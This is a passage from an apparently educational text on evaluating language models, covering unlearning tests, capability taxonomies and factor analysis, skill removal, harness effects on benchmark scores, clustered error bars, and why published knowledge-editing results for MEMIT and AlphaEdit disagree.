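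They compared WHP+ with their own method, DF-MCQ. WHP+ trains a model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. DF-MCQ trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on people with Wikipedia pages.

| Model | Right on multiple choice | Entropy | Declines open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
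| Before unlearning | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0% |
| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 9.2% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 92.7% |

After WHP+, the model answered open questions incorrectly but still chose the correct option on multiple-choice questions much more often than the 20% expected from guessing. It also answered "yes" to every yes/no question about the target, whether or not that was correct.

The evidence that DF-MCQ removes knowledge is less independent than it looks. The method trains the model to give flat answers to multiple-choice questions, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model declined to answer. On yes/no questions, the model answered "yes" to 78% of the true statements and to 58–66% of the false ones in the main test. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference could be chance or a trace of the original knowledge. Sun and colleagues think there is no clear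 boundary between removing knowledge and hiding it.

They treat a refusal as a sign of success, whereas Savelli and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model was trained on the data. Either can be right, depending on how the same model responds when it has no information, which a developer can check by asking about invented people. If the model declines those questions as well, its refusal to discuss Camila reveals little, but if it usually guesses, the refusal shows that it responds differently to questions about her. Even a removal that passes all these tests may not last, because further training can bring removed material back.

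### What to settle before accepting a request

Before promising to remove Camila, a book or a field, a developer should agree on the answers to these questions with whoever is asking.

1. Does the request concern certain documents, or the information wherever it came from? If it concerns documents, the model may still be able to answer questions about their content.
2. Who will write the forget set, and from what source? Someone should check that it covers the target and doesn't include another person's data.
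3. What happens to shared facts, such as Camila's marriage? Xavier may want the model to keep it.
4. Which nearby subjects must the model still know, and how much loss on them is acceptable?
5. Are some uses of the knowledge still allowed? If so, the test needs harmful and harmless questions about the same subject.
6. Should the model decline questions about the target, or answer as if it had never heard of it?
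7. Who will write the final test? It should be someone who hasn't seen the forget set, and it should include open, multiple-choice and mixed questions.

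## Testing skills and capabilities

Working out how two people are related is a skill rather than a fact. Skills often matter most when developers and governments judge whether a model is useful or dangerous.

### Why skills are harder to separate than facts

Someone testing a model's knowledge of facts can start from an existing collection such as Wikidata. There is no comparable list of skills, and answering a single test question usually takes several skills.

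Suppose a tester describes the family to a model and asks how Wyatt is related to Camila's mother. The model has to interpret the question, find the two relevant facts and combine them to get "grandson". If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will answer about 73% (0.9³) of such questions correctly. A model that never fails at the first two steps but combines facts correctly only 73% of the time gets the same score.

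The simplest way to define a skill is to name it after a benchmark, so that a good score on a mathematics benchmark counts as mathematical reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists several reasons to distrust this. Models may have seen the questions during training, some of the official answers are wrong, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. The label may also describe only part of what the test requires. In the "Geometric shapes" task, for example, the model reads drawing code and identifies the shape it would produce. Kearns thinks this also requires parsing formulas and common sense.

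### A list drawn up by experts

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, started from textbooks on human cognition instead of existing benchmarks. They divided capabilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills, arranged in three layers:

| Layer | Domains |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Meaning in language, language in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) |
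| Integrative | Monitoring one's own thinking, social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

A domain belongs in a higher layer if people develop it later or if it builds on other domains. Moral reasoning, for example, builds on theory of mind, because judging an action often requires knowing what the person intended. Fang and colleagues treat these relations as hypotheses about language models, which might not depend on the same supporting skills as people do.

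They then used the scheme to sort 15,934 papers about language models from four conferences. Three AI models labelled each paper, and a fourth settled the harder cases. Of these papers, 21.3% directly studied reasoning and only 0.7% directly studied theory of mind. Within a domain, researchers often studied just one subskill. Of the papers on attention, 99.3% covered selective attention and 21.9% covered sustained attention, so a claim that a model is good at "attention" probably rests on tests of selective attention.

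Two cognitive scientists independently labelled 50 papers. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that trained people can apply the scheme fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the AI labels were right.

Researchers differ on whether planning is part of reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities and counts multistep planning problems as tests of reasoning. Fang and colleagues put planning in a separate domain, one layer above reasoning. A model that handles logic puzzles well but plans badly therefore has one uneven capability under the first scheme and two capabilities, one strong and one weak, under the second.

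### Letting the scores decide

Factor analysis looks for skills in the scores themselves. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests may depend on the same underlying ability, called a factor. Here are invented correlations between four tests across many models, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no linear relationship:

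| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Sarcasm | Puns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Algebra | 0.72 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Sarcasm | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Puns | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1 |

The tests fall into two pairs, which suggests one factor for mathematics and another for humour. The basic model is

scores = loadings × factors + errors

where a loading states how strongly a test depends on a factor, and the errors cover whatever is peculiar to each test. With all quantities on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.8 for algebra give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For tests of different factors, we also multiply by the correlation between the factors. If that is 0.25 and sarcasm has a loading of 0.9, arithmetic and sarcasm correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.20.

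Even a table this tidy doesn't show whether there are two skills or three. The same correlations would arise from one general ability and two special ones, with each pair of tests depending on the general ability and one of the special ones.

Kearns applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025. The models were tested on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen for its difficulty. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging sentences about sports and solving a puzzle about who is lying, and the highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects.

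A statistical check on the raw scores suggested five factors, so Kearns fitted five in each analysis. The table shows how much of the tests' shared variation the largest factors explained.

| Analysis | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72% | 16% | 12% at most |
| Scores rescaled to allow for guessing and for the limit of 100% | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Rescaled scores, with model size included | 41% | 36% | 14% |

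Larger models generally scored higher on the dominant factor in the first row. Kearns concludes that this factor mostly stands in for size, and that earlier researchers who found a general ability in language models had also mistaken size for ability. Kearns instead proposes the analysis in the last row, called the structured capabilities model. It assumes that a model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its test scores, and it allows for error in each test.

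The table doesn't fully support this conclusion. The dominant factor split up when Kearns rescaled the scores, and adding size afterwards changed almost nothing. The three main factors in the last row still depend substantially on size. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from each test separately, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something other than the number of weights still makes models good or bad at many tasks at once. The amount and quality of training data are obvious candidates.

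Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The advantage over the earlier method wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The number of factors varies between studies. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 using 29 models, and that Ilić and Gignac found two in 2024 using 591. The two studies used different tests, and factor analysis can find only skills on which the chosen models differ. If every model in the sample could read English equally well, reading English wouldn't appear as a factor, even though every test would depend on it.

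### Skills as pieces of a network

It might be possible to find skills inside a model instead. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network learns separate units they call quanta. Each quantum is an indivisible module for a piece of knowledge or a basic skill, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out a procedure. In their account, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first.

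They propose this to explain why models improve so steadily as they grow. If the quanta are ranked by how often they help to predict text, the model assumes

frequency of quantum *k* ∝ *k*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>

A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has

avoidable prediction error ∝ *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>

because the remaining error comes from all the rarer quanta it lacks. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, the error falls with model size in the same way. For a family of language models called Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured *α* as 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable error, since 2<sup>−0.083</sup> is 0.94.

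They demonstrated the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each, a network had to decide whether a particular set of three bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The network learned individual tasks abruptly, generally starting with the most common, while its average error fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in language models, where predictions on most tokens improved at several model sizes. This suggests that predicting most tokens requires several quanta.

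To look for real quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million weights predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those with similar gradients. Qin and colleagues later used the same kind of measure to predict the side effects of edits. One group contained different numbers that all continued a numerical sequence, and continuing a sequence is recognisably a skill. Many of the other groups made sense too.

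This method can't count a model's skills, because the researchers set the number of groups, at 400 in their main examples. It also puts each token in one group, although their results suggest that most tokens need several quanta. Group sizes fell with rank at a rate of −1.24, compared with the predicted rate of −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but weak evidence for it.

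Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Gradual improvement might not be made up of discrete steps. They also treat quanta as independent, though some skills may be learnable only after others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their theory with a "domino" model of learning and finds that the domino model's predictions seem closer to published results on some points. The idea of quanta is still useful for predicting how models improve, even if it doesn't identify where one skill ends and the next begins. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea to explain why making a model larger helps more when there is more unique text to train on.

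### Removing one skill

If skills were separate pieces, a developer could delete one without affecting the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this on small networks, using tasks that build on one another. A simple task was to decide whether four particular bits contained an odd number of ones. A composite task was to decide the same for all 16 bits from four simple tasks.

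Of 40 networks trained on the simple and composite tasks together, 27 learned the composite one, while none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples. A likely explanation is that the networks solve the simple tasks first and then combine the answers. If so, removing a simple skill would also remove the composite skill that needs it, much as removing a supporting fact removes whatever follows from it.

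The researchers then trained networks on two composite tasks that used different bits, and tried to remove one task while keeping the other. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the task they wanted to keep. Even after they deleted as many as they could without losing that task, a little more training often restored some of the network's ability to do the other. The results varied a lot with the network's random starting weights.

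Training the network further before deleting neurons worked better. The researchers trained it on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. After this training, they couldn't recover the unwanted task however many or few neurons they deleted.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to turn Llama 3.2 1B into a smaller model that only needed to predict Python code. After some further training, models with parts deleted at random did about as well as models missing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Llama 3.2 1B therefore doesn't seem to have separate sets of neurons for Python and for everything else, or at least this method didn't find them. They tested the language models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show which other skills the models lost.

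Side effects are clearer when researchers try to remove only the harmful use of a subject. In Kale and Harris's tests, gradient ascent removed most of the harmful answers but made the model nearly useless on harmless questions about the same subjects. A developer who removes a skill should then test the skills it builds on, the skills that build on it, and the skills that use the same subject matter for another purpose.

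### What it takes to say that a model can reason

Psychologists have long had to show that a test measures what its makers say it measures, a property called construct validity. Freiesleben compares three accounts of what it requires.

On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom defends, an ability has to exist, and differences in it have to cause differences in test scores. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence has to justify the conclusions people draw from a score. On the nomological account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, an ability gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to tasks and other abilities. The table also includes Kearns's statistical proposal.

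| Account | What "the model can reason" would require |
|---|---|
| Causal | Something inside the model is its reasoning ability, and differences in it produce differences in reasoning scores |
| Inferential | Evidence supports each step from the score to the intended conclusion, for example that the model can safely fill in tax forms |
| Nomological | Across models, reasoning scores go with those on related abilities, such as working memory, and not with those on unrelated ones, such as emotional intelligence |
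| Kearns | Across many models, reasoning tests share a factor that allows for model size and test error, and it helps to predict scores on new tests; this model scores highly on it |

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning, so no one can currently provide the evidence the causal account requires. The inferential account helps little in deciding what reasoning is. The nomological account's network of relations helps more, and it is easier to test on models than on people because a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests.

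Freiesleben would have researchers write down the expected relations before they design any benchmark. They would then build tests for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score and check the correlations. If a model scores very highly on reasoning and very poorly on working memory, either the tests are bad or the theory is wrong for language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

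Borsboom objects that correlations of any size are never enough to show what a test measures. Kearns's data give this objection some support. When almost all tests correlate with one another, it is easy to show that reasoning tests correlate but hard to show that they measure reasoning rather than some more general quality. The theory also comes from research on people, and a network that fits people may be wrong for language models. Still, stating the expected correlations in advance makes it possible to refute a claim about reasoning, which a benchmark's name alone does not.

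In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt an account of human abilities to models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The account depends heavily on what trying means for a model.

Their account helps explain why a bad score may not show inability. A model that declines to explain how a virus spreads hasn't tried, so its refusal doesn't show whether it could. One lucky success doesn't show a capability either, because success has to be reliable. To show that a model can reason, a tester would need to get it to attempt a range of reasoning problems and find that it usually solves them. This evidence concerns one model, while the correlations in the nomological account concern a population of models, so a careful tester would want both.

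### The model or the software around it

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which built the test.

The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The adapted run scored higher despite costing less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard run.

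OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% as the model's score, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness. The harness does explain the difference of about 37 points between that run and the standard one, because the weights were the same in both. But a harness can't solve a puzzle by itself, and the standard run used one too, so neither run's score measures the model alone.

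It makes more sense to say that a model has a capability with a particular harness than to say that it has the capability in general. On Harding and Sharadin's account, we would also have to specify the conditions under which the model tries. Preserving the model's reasoning can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

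The choice of harness depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A researcher comparing two models should use the same harness for both, though it may suit one better than the other. A customer should test the complete system they would buy. Someone assessing whether a model could help with an attack should assume the best harness an attacker could plausibly build, because a low score on a weaker one would be falsely reassuring.

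### One heading, two success rates

Broad categories can also hide large differences within one system. Suppose a company reports a single success rate for the research tasks its staff give to AI agents, and the agents succeed at 80% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 20% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users.

An average over such different tasks depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If the staff handed over only these two kinds of work, in equal numbers, the agents would complete 50% of the tasks. If four out of five tasks were monitoring, the agents would complete 68%, even though they were no better at either kind. Researchers are likely to hand over more of the work that agents do well, so part of a rise in the overall rate could come from a change in the mix. For a manager who wants to know whether an agent can write serving code, the 20% rate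 is the relevant one.

The gap between 80% and 20% wouldn't prove that monitoring and writing serving code are separate skills. Both might depend on the same ability, with serving code requiring more of it, just as a student can pass an easy mathematics exam and fail a hard one. To find out, someone would have to give both kinds of task to many models and check whether those best at monitoring are also best at writing serving code.

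## Counting facts and comparing studies

MEMIT's success rate at inserting CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B varies widely between papers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report 65.7% in *AlphaEdit*, and Liu and colleagues report 97.4% in their paper on specificity scores. Yang and colleagues report 99.8% or 88.2%, depending on how they score the answers.

A gap between the scores of two model-editing studies may come from differences in what each study counted as one item, how it made the edits, what the model had to do to pass, which items the score includes, or how the unedited model scored. If the studies match on all of these, they disagree only if the gap is larger than chance would produce.

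### How many independent questions are there?

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if researchers drew new questions of the same kind. For questions with right or wrong answers,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and 50% right answers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 47% to 53%.

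The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which ten questions about Camila's marriage are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating related questions as a cluster and correcting the standard error:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s̄*))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

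If every fact has *m* questions, and scores on two questions about the same fact have a correlation of *ρ*, the correction is simple:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

effective number of questions = *n* / design effect

The table shows how this affects a test of 100 facts, with ten questions per fact, when the model answers half of the 1,000 questions correctly.

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective number of questions | Standard error (points) |
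|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 357 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. Writing ten more paraphrases for each fact would raise the effective number of questions only from 182 to 190. Testing another 100 facts, with ten questions each, would double it to 364.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. When Miller tested Anthropic models on MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. With ten versions of each problem, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

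The right cluster may be larger than a single fact. If a test covers several facts about each person, and a model tends to know either most of them or few, the researcher should cluster by person. If a researcher makes 2,000 edits to the same model, the edits also share whatever damage they do to it. To learn how much the result depends on the choice and order of edits, the researcher has to repeat the whole run with different edits and orders.

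Testing two methods on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends first calculating the difference on each question, because some questions are easier than others for both methods. Suppose each method's score has a standard error of 3.7 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 5.2 points if we treat them as independent, but 3.7 points if the methods' results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions.

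Detecting a small improvement takes many facts. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With a design effect of 5.5, the same test would need about 5,330 questions on 533 facts. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, most papers on language model evaluation have treated scores as exact measurements and left out error bars.

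The usual standard error formula also fails on very small test sets. It gives zero for a method that passes all 18 of its tests, although a method with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 18 about 15% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of error bar with fewer than a few hundred data points. Exact binomial intervals are safer for small numbers of independent pass-or-fail results.

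### Averaging over questions, facts or people

The ranking of two methods can reverse depending on what a researcher averages over. Suppose methods A and B each edit three facts about Camila and one about Pedro. One of these facts, a marriage, has more test questions than the others because more follows from it.

| Edited fact | Questions | Right with A | Right with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camila's marriage | 10 | 9 | 5 |
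| Camila's birthplace | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Camila's job | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedro's birthplace | 2 | 2 | 0 |

We can average over all 16 questions. We can also work out a percentage for each fact and average those, or average the percentages for each person first and then average the two people's scores.

| Average over | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Facts | 47.5% | 62.5% |
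| People | 65.0% | 41.7% |

Method A does better when results are averaged over questions or people, and method B does better when they are averaged over facts. In an average over questions, the marriage gets ten sixteenths of the weight, which may only reflect how many questions someone found easy to write. An average over people gives Pedro's single fact as much weight as Camila's three facts combined.

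A developer who has to correct a list of facts should normally average over facts. If each person has made a separate request, it makes more sense to average over people and also report the worst result, because a good result for one person does not help another. Researchers who publish their results for every question let readers calculate whichever average they need.

### Which edits does the score include?

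Some tests leave out items for good reasons, but this makes comparisons harder. Yang and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, which left 12,715 questions for Llama 2 7B, 10,213 for Mistral 7B and 10,467 for Llama 3 8B. A difference between two models could therefore come partly from the questions. For their experiments with successive edits, they avoided this problem by choosing questions that all the models had got wrong.

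A test by Park and Jo shows that selection after the edit is harder to correct. They adapted MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The adapted method often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because it prepared the edit only for a fully masked answer, while the models fill in an answer step by step. Their correction also prepares the edit for partly completed answers.

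They then tried 100 edits from RippleEdits and tested an edit's consequences only if the edit itself had worked. This left between 18 and 99 edits for each of the six combinations of model and method. The table shows the results for logical generalization, which tests facts that follow by a rule.

| Model and method | Edits that worked | Score on these edits | Score on edits that worked with both methods |
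|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, adapted MEMIT | 18 | 33% | 33% |
| LLaDA, with the correction | 58 | 14% | 33% |
| Dream, adapted MEMIT | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Dream, with the correction | 70 | 22% | 50% |

The correction seems to more than halve the score, but it also made many more edits work, and the additional edits were generally harder. On the edits that worked with both methods, the score didn't change. Park and Jo therefore warn against comparing scores from different sets of edits. The last column is weak evidence too, because only nine shared edits on LLaDA and eight on Dream had tests of this kind.

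A developer with 100 requests might prefer to count every failed edit as zero. If the tests were equally common among all the edits, the correction would then raise the overall score from about 6% to 8% on LLaDA and from 10% to 15% on Dream. The correction looks harmful, neutral or helpful depending on the denominator. Counting every request suits someone choosing a method, while counting only the shared edits is better for finding out whether the correction itself interferes with consequences.

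### Two results for MEMIT

Fang et al. and Liu et al. report opposite rankings of MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The columns below describe their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with Fang et al. first.

| | Successive batches | Single batch |
|---|---|---|
| One item | A CounterFact triple with a new object | The same |
| Edits | 2,000, in 20 batches of 100 | 2,000 at once |
| Test | The new answer is more probable than the old one | The same |
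| Denominator | All 2,000 edits | All 2,000 edits |
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 97.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.6% |

AlphaEdit leads by 33 points in the first column and trails by about 2 in the second. The 32-point gap between the two MEMIT scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance can't explain it. The unedited models' scores are nearly identical, which suggests both papers used the same model and test. The clearest remaining difference is that Fang and colleagues made the edits in successive batches.

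This is a plausible cause, because each batch changes the weights that the next one starts from, so damage can build up. Liu and colleagues also note that the keys for existing knowledge drift as the weights change, while researchers commonly keep using the keys they calculated at the start. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best when they made all the edits in one batch and that its performance fell sharply as the batches got smaller. Their result supports the explanation, but they used different questions and stricter scoring, so it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

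The 65.7% probably doesn't mean that MEMIT inserted two-thirds of the facts. The test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a badly damaged model that chose at random would score 50%. MEMIT's specificity in the same experiment, which also depends on comparing two answers, fell from 89.5% to 51.6%. On ZsRE, which doesn't use a pair of answers, MEMIT scored 34.6%, slightly below the unedited model's 37.0%. In Liu and colleagues' single batch, it scored 92.3% on ZsRE.

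The two papers are therefore compatible if MEMIT can insert 2,000 facts into Llama 3 at once but ruins the model over 20 rounds. To confirm this, someone would have to run both versions with the same code and the same facts. Some of the pattern would still need explaining, because MEMIT scored 98.6% on GPT-J in successive batches, so successive batches don't ruin every model. AlphaEdit also scored 3.3 points lower in the single batch, which is too large a gap to be chance and can't be explained by accumulated damage.

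Yang and colleagues' figures don't contradict either paper. The team started each edit from the original model, so damage couldn't accumulate across edits. It measured 99.8% with teacher forcing and 88.2% when the model generated text freely.

Readers should also check what a published error bar measures. Fang and colleagues report MEMIT's score as 65.65 ± 0.47, but the standard error for 2,000 edits would be 1.06 points. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the table may show that standard deviation next to a score given as a percentage.

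### A difference that remains

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated Fang and colleagues' experiment with the original code. They used the same model, number of edits and batch size. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact:

| Measure | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy after editing | 98.90 | 99.25 |
| Consistency before editing | 24.14 | 3.55 |
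| Consistency after editing | 32.40 | 3.44 |

The efficacy scores differ by no more than chance would explain. Consistency, which compares text the model writes about the edited fact with reference text, is almost ten times lower in the reproduction. It was already much lower there before any edits, so editing can't be the only cause.

Suresh and Hariharan suspected that the text-generation code was at fault. When it processes several prompts together, it starts generating where the shortest one ends, which may garble the longer ones. After they switched to a standard function and ran the prompts one at a time, the unedited model's consistency moved closer to the published value. The edited model's consistency stayed low, and its text was still incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the remaining disagreement came from another fault in the code or from damage caused by editing.

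The unedited model's score can also show that a paper has described its test wrongly. Suresh and Hariharan define specificity as the share of predictions that stay the same after editing. By that definition an unedited model should score 100%, but their table gives 89.48%, which is very close to the 89.3% that Liu and colleagues found by checking whether the right answer was more probable than the new one. When Liu and colleagues required the exact right answer, the same unedited model scored 21.3%. Two papers could therefore report "specificity" scores 68 points apart for the same unedited model on the same dataset.

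### A reporting template

Most of these comparisons would be easier if papers stated six things. The example is for a study of 1,000 edits, one of which records that Camila has divorced Xavier and married Pedro.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The unit | One triple with its date: (Camila, husband, Pedro), from 2026 |
| Its equivalents | Five paraphrases, the inverse (Pedro, wife, Camila) and the same questions in Spanish |
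| Its consequences | The job of Camila's husband is now Pedro's job, and Xavier is her former husband |
| What must stay | Wyatt is still Camila's child, her birthplace is the same, and answers to 500 unrelated questions match those from before the edits |
| The test | The model writes freely and has to answer every paraphrase correctly; the unedited model takes the same test |
| The denominator | All 1,000 requested edits, made in ten successive batches of 100, with failed edits counted as zero; the average is over facts, and standard errors are clustered by person |

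A study should report the number and order of its edits because a result may not hold for a longer series. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 99.3% after 2,000 edits and 49.0% after 5,000. A study that removes a fact should include among the consequences any supporting facts that the model also has to lose.
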